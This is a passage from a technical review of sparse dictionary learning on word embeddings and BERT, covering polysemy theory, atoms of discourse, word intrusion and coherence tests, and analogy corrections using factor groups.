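This shows that "king" rarely appears among bedding words in Wikipedia, but without a matching figure for Common Crawl, it doesn't show that the two corpora differ. If royal words were 30 times ahead there too, the count would explain nothing. The averages are also raw counts. "Prince" and "throne" are probably more common in Wikipedia than "pillow" and "futon", so many words unrelated to kings might also occur more often near the royal set. Dividing by the words' overall frequency would correct for that. But "queen" is near the top of both lists, and when "king" and "queen" occur together in Wikipedia, the subject is usually royalty. That inflates the bedding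 average, so the true ratio may be above 30.

It is also unclear what is missing from the Wikipedia vectors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a factor for bedding is hard to get from Wikipedia. This could mean that the dictionary contains no such factor, or that it contains one that is active for "pillow" but not for "king". Only the second would be a finding about "king". Common Crawl is also much larger than Wikipedia, so rare uses have more chances to affect its vectors, and the comparison involves a single pair of models.

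It is still very plausible that "king" contains the "bedding" factor because of king-size beds, since another reason is hard to think of. A stronger test would add furniture pages to the Wikipedia training text and train again. If the explanation is right, "bedding" should then appear in "king" and "queen" but not in "emperor".

### Why the senses of a word might add up

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, had already explained how one vector can hold several meanings. They treat "tie" as several unrelated words with the same spelling: tie1 for the piece of clothing, tie2 for the drawn match and tie3 for the act of tying. They claim that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors these words would have had separately.

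The theory behind this is a simple model of how text is generated. The model represents what the text is about at any moment, called the discourse, as a vector c of length 1. The probability that word w comes next is proportional to exp(c·w), so the most likely words are those whose vectors point the same way as c. Every few words, c moves a short distance. Two discourses with a dot product of 0.85 or more produce nearly the same words, while those below 0.5 are largely unrelated. The model is unrealistic, but it leads to a training objective in which the dot product of two word vectors should match their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance.

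Suppose we replace two unrelated words everywhere with one new spelling, and the rarer word is r times as frequent as the common one, with r below 1. The words that accompanied the rarer word still occur near the new one as often as before, but the new word is 1 + 1/r times as frequent as the rarer one was. Their PMI with it therefore falls by log(1 + 1/r). For the words that accompanied the common word, PMI falls by only log(1 + r).

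In the simplest case, all the companions of a word have the same dot product P with its old vector. Shrinking that vector to 1 − log(1 + 1/r)/P of its length then produces exactly the lower PMI. If P is 7, which means that the companions occur near the word about 1,100 times as often as by chance, the new vector contains these amounts of the two old ones:

| Frequency of rarer word to common word | Amount of common word's vector | Amount of rarer word's vector |
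|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1 to 100 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A meaning that accounts for about one use in a hundred keeps a third of its vector, far more than its share of the text. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm. At one use in a thousand, the rarer meaning almost disappears, because the words that accompany it occur near the new word barely more often than by chance.

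The derivation assumes that the two words share no co-occurring words and that their vectors are at right angles. These assumptions are reasonable for a country and a teacup, but less so for an apple as a fruit and an apple as an ingredient.

They also tested the claim on the English Wikipedia, which has three billion words. They picked two words at random, counted every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one artificial word, and computed a vector for it while leaving all other word vectors unchanged. They repeated this to make 100 artificial words with a wide range of frequency ratios. The new vector always lay close to the plane through the two original vectors. The cosine of the angle between the new vector and the plane averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.02, whereas a random direction in 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with any given plane.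 The coefficient of the more frequent word's vector was close to 1, and the coefficient of the rarer word's vector fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio. The correlation was −0.67, so individual artificial words strayed quite far from that line.

This experiment is better evidence than any decomposition of "apple" because the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. Lower-casing the text accidentally merged "China" and "china" in much the same way. But two words drawn at random are nearly always unrelated, while many real words have meanings that overlap, so the experiment is weaker evidence about those words.

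### Atoms of discourse

Arora and colleagues use sparse coding to find the parts that make up the vector for "tie". They call their factors "atoms of discourse" and allow each word at most five out of about 2,000, because these numbers worked best when they tried different settings. Their method permits negative amounts of an atom, but nearly all the amounts came out positive. They think this is because the discourses that produce a word explain its appearances better than the discourses that don't. The mostly positive amounts give some support to Zhang and colleagues' later decision to rule out negative activations.

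About a tenth of the atoms made no sense. Some were artifacts of Wikipedia, such as an atom for its editors' user names, and another consisted of the surnames of people called Albert. Arora and colleagues removed such atoms and the 25 shared by the most words, which left 2,095.

The five atoms for "bank" give a fair picture of the results:

| Words nearest to the atom | Meaning of "bank" it suggests |
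|---|---|
| hsbc, banks, citibank, banking | financial institution |
| river, tributaries, watershed, flows | side of a river |
| believe, own, why, understand | perhaps relying on something, as in "bank on" |
| masjid, chowk, bazar, mahal | none |
| hermetic, occult, freemasonry, thelema | none |

Arora and colleagues warn that the last one or two atoms are often mistakes. Two other meanings, a row of similar things and the tilting of an aircraft, have no atom here.

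Other words have several atoms for one meaning. "Tie" has two atoms about sport, one near "season", "league" and "championship" and the other near "goalless", "equaliser" and "replay". "Chair" has one atom near "graduated" and "doctorate" and another near "urology" and "neurology", and both probably come from its use to mean a university professorship.

A sense belongs to one word, so an atom, which many words share, can hardly be a sense by itself. There are 2,095 atoms for a vocabulary of 68,430 words. At most, a sense could be a word paired with an atom, such as "bank" in the context of rivers. Atoms also combine as topics do. When Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to the atoms themselves, representing each with at most two of 200 broader factors, the atom for biochemistry was roughly the sum of biology and chemistry. They acknowledge the resemblance to topic models, an older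 family of methods that sort texts by theme.

Whether this counts as finding senses depends on how one defines a sense. Arora and colleagues follow the linguist J. R. Firth, for whom different senses are different distributions of neighbouring words. They recall an old argument over whether "paint" means the same thing in "paint the wall" and "paint a mural". By their definition it doesn't, because the two uses occur near different words. A method that sorts a word's uses by their neighbours will then find senses almost by definition. By a lexicographer's standard, it succeeds only when each meaning occurs in a different subject area. In British football, "tie" can mean either a match in a knockout cup or a drawn result. Both meanings occur in the same match reports, so an atom for football cannot separate them.

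Dictionaries are not a perfect standard either. Arora and colleagues used the atoms to find Wikipedia sentences that illustrate a word's different meanings. For "ring", the top sentence was about commutative rings in mathematics, a sense missing from WordNet, a large dictionary database that researchers often use as a reference. The preprint stated that sparse coding recovers the senses, but the abstract of the journal version, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (Arora, 2018), states a little more cautiously that it recovers vectors that "approximately capture" them.

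### The police lineup

To measure how well the atoms match dictionary senses, Arora and colleagues devised a test modelled on a police lineup. Students chose 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total, about 3.5 per word, and described each sense with eight related words. For the tool sense of "axe", these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". A person or program is given one of the ambiguous words and 20 senses, and has to pick out the senses that belong to the word. The others are drawn at random from other words.

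The program takes the atoms of the word and of its inflected forms, such as plurals and past tenses. It then finds the two senses that best match each atom and returns the senses with the highest scores overall. Ten graduate students in science and engineering took the same test. In the table, precision is the share of picks that are correct, and recall is the share of true senses found. The last row shows the result expected from picking at random.

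| Who picks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers of English | 85% | 79% |
| Non-native speakers | 74% | 54% |
| Atoms, two picks per word | 76% | 50% |
| Atoms, four picks per word | 63% | 70% |
| Chance, four picks per word | 18% | 20% |

The program does far better than chance, and Arora and colleagues compare its performance to a non-native speaker's. But they tested only five such speakers, each on 20 of the words, and the speakers' precision ranged from 51 to 94 per cent. When Arora and colleagues used GloVe vectors instead of their own, precision and recall each fell by less than one point, so the result isn't specific to their training method.

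Because the wrong senses are chosen at random, matching the general topic can be enough to pass the test, without matching a definition. For "bank", it is enough to recognise that rivers are relevant and axes are not. Telling a savings bank from a blood bank would be harder. The score is also the sum of two parts, how closely the sense's eight words match the atom and how closely they match the vector of the ambiguous word itself. The second part needs no sparse coding, so a run with only that part would show how much the atoms contribute.

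### Rare senses

Some words in the test have as many as 14 senses, but a word can have only five atoms, so some senses must be missed. Arora and colleagues suggest showing a person the 20 closest atoms instead of the top five, along with a few sample sentences. They say this usually recovers most of the missing senses, because people are better at recognising a word's meanings than at listing them all from memory. The method also works better for nouns than for other parts of speech.

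Zhang and colleagues set no limit on the number of factors, but their penalty removes small activations, which has a similar effect on rare senses. A sense can also be missing because the dictionary has no factor for its subject. If only a few dozen words in the vocabulary would use a factor, including it among the 1,000 may not lower the training error much.

This makes the missing "bedding" factor in "king" more puzzling. By the formula above, with P at 7, a meaning 30 times rarer than the main one should keep about half its vector. That should be enough to survive a penalty of 0.5, since a typical vector is about 7 units long. This calculation is rough, because the ratio of 30 compares average counts for two sets of words rather than the frequencies of two meanings, and GloVe's objective isn't quite the one in the theory. Still, it suggests that either "king" as a bed size is much rarer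 in Wikipedia than one use in 30, or the Wikipedia dictionary has no factor for bedding.

### One vector for each occurrence

A word vector can at best represent the meanings a word may have. It cannot show which meaning applies in a given sentence, because the word has the same vector in every sentence. In a transformer such as BERT, the vector for "left" starts out nearly the same in every sentence, and each layer then adds information from the surrounding words. A factor could therefore be active on some occurrences of "left" but not others.

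Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun looked for such factors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They trained one dictionary on the vectors from all twelve layers of BERT. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so they expected a vector in a high layer to still contain what the lower layers contributed. Zhang and colleagues had let common words dominate training, but they gave frequent words less weight so that each word in the vocabulary would contribute equally.

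Yun and colleagues average a factor's 1,000 largest activations in each layer to find out where it emerges. Factors that peak in the early layers usually go with particular words. For example, factor 30 goes with "left", and at the input its top examples mix several meanings, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 2, most of the top examples are about leaving, and by layer 4, according to Yun and colleagues, all of them are.

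They tested this factor on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which people have marked the part of speech of every word. Using only the activation of factor 30 in layer 4, a simple classifier had to decide whether "left" was a verb:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard part-of-speech tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| BERT with further training for tagging | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
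| Factor 30 alone | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |

The classifier does strikingly well with only one number. But its 0.2-point lead over BERT means little, because it handles only one word, while the taggers have to handle every word in the language. It also needed labelled examples of "left", at least to find the right threshold.

The test checks part of speech, not dictionary sense, and the factor may also capture only part of speech. Yun and colleagues describe its meaning as "leaving, exiting", but the 15 examples they print for layer 4 include a man who left everything to his son in a will, a story that its author left unfinished and a government that left thousands unemployed. In all three, "left" is a form of the verb "leave" but does not mean "exited".

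Factor 33 fits its definition less well. Yun and colleagues define it as light that makes things visible, and say that its top examples in layer 4 all have that sense. But their examples include a light-brown Volkswagen, where the word means pale, and a light-industrial building, where it means not heavy. Three more are figurative, such as pirates shown "in a sympathetic light". The factor seems to follow the word more closely than the sense. Another early factor, which they call "plants", is active on trees as well as plants, so it looks more like a subject than a word sense.

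From about layer 6 upwards, the factors respond to patterns that stretch over several words. One responds to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres. None of its top 200 examples fit this description in layers 4 and 6, but 64.5 per cent did in layer 8 and 95.5 per cent in layer 10. Another responds to football seasons written as "2001–02". A few factors depend on longer stretches of text, including one for the opening of a biography and one for phrases that repeat. To find which parts of the passage mattered for these factors, Yun and colleagues blanked out random words and measured how the activation changed. Bracketed conversions, season names and biographical openings are all common in encyclopaedias, so the corpus probably shaped this dictionary too.

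They also rewrote sentences to see whether a factor follows its description. Factor 35 is supposed to detect several adjectives in a row, and its top example is a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". These are its activations in layer 8:

| Version of the sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
| Other favourable adjectives | 9.2 |
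| Unfavourable adjectives | 8.2 |
| Three of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral words such as "smooth" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives blanked out | 5.3 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

The factor appears to respond to the language of reviews as well as to the grammar. Yun and colleagues conclude that the activation rises as the text gets closer to the pattern, but the neutral version has a longer run of adjectives than the version with three removed and a lower activation. Neutral words also lower the activation more than hostile ones do. The top examples could not have shown the effect of review language, because most of them are reviews.

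Sparse autoencoders have since extended this approach to much larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million factors on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 factors were active at once. The best-known factor responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Such a factor is closer to a concept than to a sense of any word. Rare meanings remain a problem at this scale, as Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a factor for it. However, about 65 per cent of the factors in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million word pieces. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation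 of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words and found that designs with a better balance of accuracy and sparsity do not necessarily have more factors with a single meaning. It also found that a language model's deeper layers help to tell a word's meanings apart, as does attention, which brings in information from other words.

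## Blind tests of whether a factor's words belong together

When Zhang and colleagues saw a medical theme in the top words of factor 59, they knew that all the words came from one factor. Readers looking for a theme can often find one anyway, sometimes even in random sentences, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The word intrusion test guards against this by hiding a word from outside the group among a factor's top words and asking a judge to pick it out. If the top words have something in common, the added word should be easy to spot.

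### How the test works

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues introduced the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). These models describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The researchers took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic and a high probability in another. The low probability makes the intruder less likely to fit the topic, and the high probability elsewhere helps ensure that judges don't reject it just because it is rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when shown "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

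For word vectors, the test uses the words with the largest activations instead of the most probable ones. For example, it could combine "mattress", "pillow", "bed" and "futon" from Zhang and colleagues' "bedding" factor with "physician", a top word of the "medical" factor, as the intruder. A judge would easily spot "physician". But "queen" is also near the top of the bedding list. If it replaced "bed", a judge who didn't think of bed sizes might well pick "queen", which would count as a mistake. Similarly, one of Chang and colleagues' topics consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven out of eight judges chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder.

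The score is the share of judges who pick the intruder. A judge who guesses at random is right 25 per cent of the time with four words, 20 per cent with five and about 17 per cent with six, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable. To correct for guessing, one can assume that judges either know the answer or choose at random. A score of 60 per cent with five words then means that they knew the answer half the time and guessed correctly on a fifth of the rest.

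Guessing matters more when the test is used to judge whether a particular factor is readable. If 1,000 factors all had meaningless lists of five words and a single judge saw each list, about 200 would pass by luck. If three judges saw each list and all had to be right, about 8 would pass.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. Judges found the topics least coherent in the kind that usually predicted unseen text best. This may be because the model allows topics to be correlated, so an intruder may come from a closely related topic. Still, a model's fit to the data was a poor guide to whether people could interpret its topics, just as low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether factors are meaningful.

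### Results for word vectors

Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell applied the test to word vectors in 2012. They used non-negative sparse coding to compress a table of how strongly words are associated with their neighbours, and called the result non-negative sparse embedding. According to Klindt and colleagues, judges found the intruder 92 per cent of the time on its dimensions, compared with 46 per cent on those of a 300-dimensional compression by singular value decomposition, a method closely related to PCA. Despite this difference, the two kinds of vectors predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

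In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues ran a test like that of Murphy's team, with four top words and one intruder per item. They took 25 dimensions from each of four sets of word vectors and 25 from the sparse version of each set, giving 100 items for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three judges saw each item.

| Vectors | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
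| Original | 61% | 53% | 56% | 57% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Sparse | 71% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 77% | 0.45 |

All three judges did better on the sparse vectors. The gain was 14 points, but with only 100 items on each side, it is uncertain by up to about 13 points either way. This estimate is cautious because it treats the three judges as if they were one.

The choice of dimensions may also have helped the sparse vectors. Faruqui and colleagues picked the 25 dimensions on which words vary most. One original set had 50 dimensions and its sparse version had 500, so they picked half of the original dimensions but a twentieth of the sparse ones. If dimensions with high variance are easier to interpret, this selection favoured the sparse vectors.

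The text of their paper describes the rise from 57 to 71 per cent as a rise in agreement, but the table lists these figures as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70 to 77 per cent. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The kappa values are consistent with counting two judges as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. This method counts judges who pick different wrong words as agreeing, so the figures probably overstate how often the judges chose the same word.

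*SPINE* (2017) reports a larger test of the sparse autoencoder of that name, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It covered 300 randomly chosen dimensions out of 1,000 for SPINE and another 300 for Faruqui and colleagues' method, first with vectors based on GloVe and then with ones based on word2vec. According to Klindt and colleagues' summary, SPINE was more interpretable. Because the dimensions were chosen at random, the results can be generalised to the whole dictionary. If 70 per cent of 300 sampled factors pass, the figure for all 1,000 is likely to be within four or five points of that.

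*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) reports a similar test in French that compared SPINE with a version of SINr. SINr builds a network of words that occur together, divides it into communities of closely linked words and turns each community into a dimension, rather than breaking down existing vectors. Judges could mark each word with a minus, a plus or a plus-minus sign, which let them express doubt. On 200 sampled dimensions in total, they found the intruder about equally often with both methods, so readable dimensions don't depend on sparse coding in particular.

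Zhang and colleagues report no blind test. They based their claim that the factors are readable, and their estimate that fewer than a tenth are hard to name, on their own reading of the word lists. Results for related methods make it likely that many of the factors would pass a blind test, but the pass rate for this dictionary is unknown. A test would not have cost much. At the rate Chang and colleagues paid, at most 15 cents for ten items, eight judges for each of 1,000 factors would have cost at most $120 before fees.

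### Easy and difficult intruders

A score depends on the intruders as well as on the factor. Faruqui and colleagues give the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where the intruder is "identity", a top word of another dimension. A judge might choose it because the other four words have to do with ships and engineering. But a judge who saw no common subject could still choose it, because it is a noun and the other four can all be adjectives.

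Faruqui and colleagues and *SPINE* both take the intruder from the bottom half of the factor's ranking and require it to be in the top tenth of at least one other dimension. The second condition excludes very few words. If a word's ranks on different dimensions were independent, its chance of missing the top tenth on all 47 other dimensions would be under 1 per cent, and on all 299 others practically zero. So the intruder may be a rare word that stands out because it is unfamiliar, which Chang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Templeton dealt with this more directly by starting from the 20,000 most frequent words.

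Most intruders chosen at random come from a completely different subject. "Mattress" stands out among Fujian, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shanghai whether the factor represents places in China, places in Asia or places in general. "Osaka" would be a much better intruder because it stands out only if the factor represents places in China. One could find such intruders by looking for words close to the top words in the original vectors but with no activation on the factor.

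But a close intruder can make a coherent factor fail the test if that factor has a near-duplicate. Suppose that one past-tense factor is active on "walked", "talked", "asked" and "jumped", and another on "wrote" and "sang". "Wrote" has zero activation on the first factor and a high one on the second, so it qualifies as an intruder under the usual rule. A judge can't identify it by tense, because all five words are in the past tense. The judge may notice its irregular form, but otherwise the first factor may fail even though its words belong together. Taking intruders only from other factor groups would prevent many of these cases, if the grouping had put the near-duplicates together.

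Grammatical factors have another disadvantage. Chang and colleagues told their judges to consider what the words meant and to ignore grammar and spelling. A judge who followed this instruction would see nothing in common between "paid", "froze", "sang" and "walked". A test of Zhang and colleagues' factors would have to let judges consider grammar.

Results also depend on what the judges know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their texts because judges in early trials needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge to succeed. For example, "Osaka" is a fair intruder among Chinese places only for someone who knows that it is in Japan. Scores were also somewhat lower for lists whose words had many dictionary senses (correlation −0.235). Klindt and colleagues give the example "apple, orange, android", where the intruder is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating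 systems. Four top words usually give a judge more context than two, but a list with several ambiguous words may still allow more than one answer.

### Reading all the factors of one word

A dictionary could pass the word intrusion test on every factor and still produce unreadable descriptions of words, because a word may have dozens or hundreds of active factors. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) therefore propose a second requirement, vector-level interpretability, which means that a speaker should be able to make sense of all of a word's active dimensions together. They conclude that about ten active dimensions per word would be a good target, based on psychological experiments on how many features people list for a thing or hold in memory.

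One study kept only the strongest dimensions of each word in SPINE, SINr and word2vec, set the others to zero, and measured how well the cosines between words matched human ratings of similarity. With 50 dimensions left, the match was about as good as before. With ten it was worse, most clearly for word2vec, but the vectors still carried part of the information. In SINr, removing weak dimensions improved the match somewhat, perhaps because it removed noise.

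These results show that a short description can preserve much of what the similarity test measures. They don't show that people understand the description, and Guillot and colleagues leave a test with judges to later work. Their example of "mint" suggests what judges would face. The word's three strongest SINr dimensions have these top words:

| Top words | Likely connection with "mint" |
|---|---|
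| tbsp, oregano, diced, dijon | the herb |
| Gibson, gigged, charvel, Ibanez | guitars in mint condition |
| minted, minting, hoards, coinages | making coins |

In SPINE, two of the three strongest dimensions are about food, and the third has "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot" (a kind of toad).

Chang and colleagues had already devised a test that could be adapted for this purpose. Their judges saw the title and opening sentences of a document with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three were the document's strongest topics, and the judges had to pick out the fourth, which didn't belong. For word factors, the judges would see a word such as "mint" with the top words of three factors that are strong for that word and one that is inactive for it. The test of POLAR's pairs of opposites was similar.

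Klindt and colleagues suggest that word intrusion tests whether the items that strongly activate a factor belong together, while topic intrusion may show whether a factor is active where it should be. However, judges may also reject a factor that is correct. A judge who doesn't know that sellers describe used guitars as "mint" may pick the guitar factor as the intruder for that word. A judge could likewise reject "bedding" for "king", although the factor reflects how people use the word on the web. Chang and colleagues' judges found it easy to agree with the model on the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which has one narrow subject, but hard on "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce. Ambiguous words are likely to cause similar difficulty.

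### Coherence scores

Judges cost time and money, so researchers have looked for scores that a program can compute. A coherence score is the average similarity of all pairs among a factor's top items:

coherence = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ sim(i, j),

where n is the number of items and the sum runs over every pair once. Ten items make 45 pairs. In topic models, the similarity of two words is often their PMI, so a list scores highly if its words tend to occur together in text. Earlier studies found that such scores agree well with human ratings of topics.

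Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, adapted the score to vectors that represent whole sentences. One of their measures of similarity is the negative of Word Mover's Distance, which is small when the words of one sentence have close counterparts in the other according to word2vec. On captions of photographs, they give these scores, where values closer to zero are better:

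| What the score describes | Score |
|---|---|
| A dimension whose top captions describe someone or something "laying" on something | −2.32 |
| A dimension for parked vehicles, with some wrong captions | −2.83 |
| Average after sparse coding | −2.86 |
| Average of the original dimensions | −3.00 |
| A dimension with no clear meaning | −3.12 |
| Random pairs of captions | −3.12 |

Sparse coding moves the average score away from the useful baseline set by random pairs. But that average is slightly worse than the score of the vehicle dimension, whose top ten sentences mention a bowl of food and a boy on a bench. Trifonov and colleagues propose also computing the score on random sentences with non-zero activation, instead of the top ones, to find out how quickly a dimension loses its theme further down the list. They compared the scores with their own impressions of the lists, without outside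 judges. They note that sentences with a long common opening score highly, so a high score may reflect repeated wording.

Xia and Zhu replace the judge in the word intrusion test with a program. Their score, DistRatio, is the average distance between the intruder and the top five words, divided by the average distance among those five. Their equations have the fraction upside down, but their explanation and results fit this version. A score of 1 means that the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from one another.

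| Method | Starting from GloVe | Starting from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| SPINE | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Xia and Zhu | 1.27 | 1.34 |

The order of SPINE, Faruqui and colleagues' method and the original dimensions agrees with the human tests. But Xia and Zhu do not say which vectors supplied the distances. If these were the vectors that the factors came from, the test is partly circular. Suppose that two top words each have a cosine of 0.7 with a factor and have nothing else in common. The cosine between them is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is high for two words, whatever they mean. A factor that points at a tight cluster will get a good score whether or not a person would see any connection between the words.

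PMI has a milder form of this problem when it is computed from GloVe's training corpus, because it partly re-measures the co-occurrences used to train the vectors. If "armband" and "ipad" appear together on thousands of pages in Common Crawl, both the vectors and the PMI will link them. Counts from a different corpus would be a more independent check.

### A check from outside the vectors

In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (2020), Balogh, Berend and colleagues compared factors with ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts such as "a lemon is sour". They used the same number of factors and the same λ as Zhang and colleagues, but their GloVe vectors came from Wikipedia and news instead of Common Crawl. On average, a word had about 53 active factors.

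To find a label for a factor, the program compares the words that activate it with the words that ConceptNet links to each concept. Suppose that "fruit" is linked to 200 out of 50,000 words, the factor is active on 2,500, and 150 words are in both sets. Chance alone would put only 10 words in both, so the overlap is 15 times as large as expected. The score is 0.47, which is the logarithm of 15 divided by the negative logarithm of 0.003, the proportion of all words that are in both sets. Identical sets would score 1, and the program replaces negative scores with 0. The factor gets the concept with the highest score, along with any concepts very close to it, or no label if every score is 0.

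Choosing the best of many concepts will produce some good matches by luck. Balogh and colleagues therefore set aside 40 per cent of each concept's words, chose the labels without them, and checked how many of these unseen words activated the factor. A factor that activates on nearly every word would do well on this check, so they also checked whether the factor's 50 strongest words fit the label.

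Balogh and colleagues found that words with high activations on the same factor tend to be closer together in ConceptNet than words with zero activation on it. This is better evidence of shared meaning than distance between the original word vectors, because those vectors were made without ConceptNet. But the test is limited by what ConceptNet contains. The database is noisy, as they acknowledge, and it might have no concept that matches a factor for guitars in mint condition, even if that factor were easy to explain to a person.

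### Testing the label

The word intrusion test never uses the factor's label, so a coherent list of words can pass even if its label is wrong. Detecting a wrong label requires a test that uses the label to make predictions.

Researchers who study language models have developed automatic tests of this kind, and Klindt and colleagues cite a 2024 project by Juang and others as an example. In a detection test, a language model receives a label and a mixture of texts and predicts which texts activate the factor. In a fuzzing test, certain words in each text are marked, and the language model decides whether they fit the label. The marked words are sometimes the ones that activate the factor and sometimes others. Detection can be easier to pass with a vague label, because a text about hospitals may activate a factor for doctors without showing which words were responsible.

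Detection is easy to adapt to word factors. A judge, human or machine, could receive the label "medical" and twenty words, ten of which activate the factor, and try to pick out those ten. Guessing would get half right. Fuzzing has no direct counterpart, because a word vector represents a word alone, with no surrounding text in which to mark the active part.

Detection has the same weakness as word intrusion if the inactive words are too easy. With "mattress" and "liberalism" as the inactive words, "places in Asia" would score perfectly for the Chinese factor. The active words should also come from the whole list, not just the top.

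Some evidence suggests that a program can stand in for human judges, but it comes from work on images. Klindt and colleagues describe work in which people matched new images to examples of what activates a unit in a network, and an automatic version of the task gave results that correlated strongly with the human ones. Others then used automatic scoring on more than 70 million units in 835 image models. For words, a language model might be too good at the task, because it was trained on much the same kind of web text as the word vectors. It may match "armband" with "iphone" when many people would not see the connection. A high score would then mean that the label is accurate, but not necessarily that a human reader would understand the factor.

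Templeton's experiment is one of the few in which human judges saw labels. They were slightly more accurate when they saw the factor's name, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 25. This suggests that the names carry a little information about the lists, but only a little, since the judges could usually manage without them. Showing other judges a wrong but related name, such as "wasp" for a factor called "ant", would test whether the exact name matters or any hint at the subject is enough.

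## Analogy tests and edits to word vectors

If a factor stands for being female, adding it to the vector for "king" should give a vector close to the one for "queen". Zhang and colleagues tried several edits like this, and they also used factor groups to correct mistakes on a standard set of analogy questions. Unlike reading a list of a factor's top words, both experiments test whether the factor's label predicts a particular word.

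### The arithmetic

An analogy question gives three words and asks for a fourth, such as "slow" is to "slower" as "good" is to what? For words A, B and C, the usual method computes B − A + C from their vectors and picks the word whose vector is nearest to the result. This assumes that the offset, B − A, is about the same for every pair of words with the same relation.

The most common test set has 14 categories, such as capitals and their countries, or adjectives and their comparatives. Within each category, every pair of words forms a question with every other pair, so 23 capitals with their countries make 23 × 22 = 506 questions. The whole set has 19,544 questions, and a little over half of them are about grammar.

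Zhang and colleagues list some typical errors:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer from the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| worse − bad + cheap | cheaper | cheapest |
| greece − athens + beijing | china | shanghai |
| danced − dancing + enhancing | enhanced | enhance |
| wife − husband + policeman | policewoman | policemen |
| unreasonable − reasonable + competitive | uncompetitive | competition |

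All five wrong answers are closely related to C but belong to the wrong category. "Shanghai" is a city instead of a country, and "cheapest" is a superlative instead of a comparative.

### Requiring the right factor group

To correct such errors, Zhang and colleagues require the answer to have a higher activation on the relevant factor group than the words of the other category. For example, "queen" can be the answer to a question about gender only if its activation on the "female" group is higher than that of the male words in the subtask. The program presumably answers with the nearest word that meets this condition, since rejecting the nearest word without replacing it could never raise a score. They don't specify whether the answer must have a higher activation than every male word or only than their average.

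They tested this on four sets of vectors, including CBOW, a version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours instead of the other way round. The figures are percentages of correct answers, before and after adding the condition:

| Vectors | All questions | Questions about meaning | Questions about grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 72.70 → 76.63 | 79.53 → 81.16 | 67.95 → 73.47 |
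| fastText | 74.42 → 75.86 | 40.81 → 41.42 | 89.38 → 91.19 |
| CBOW | 72.56 → 75.59 | 77.22 → 77.86 | 69.32 → 74.01 |
| GloVe | 72.69 → 77.96 | 72.84 → 75.31 | 72.59 → 79.80 |

Across 14 subtasks and four sets of vectors, the score rose in 50 of the 56 comparisons, stayed the same in three and fell in three. For every set of vectors, scores improved more on the grammar subtasks than on the meaning subtasks, which fits the impression that grammatical factors are the easiest to name.

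The full results identify the subtasks only by number, but one can often work out which is which, because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of correct answers and *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) gives the number of questions in each category. The largest gain, from 67.24 to 88.51 per cent with GloVe, fits 585 and 770 correct answers out of 870, so it seems to come from third-person verb forms ("decrease" to "decreases"). The largest gain for skip-gram, from 66.38 to 87.41 per cent, probably comes from "-ing" forms ("code" to "coding"). GloVe also gained almost 20 points on another subtask, apparently the one for past-tense forms ("dancing" to "danced").

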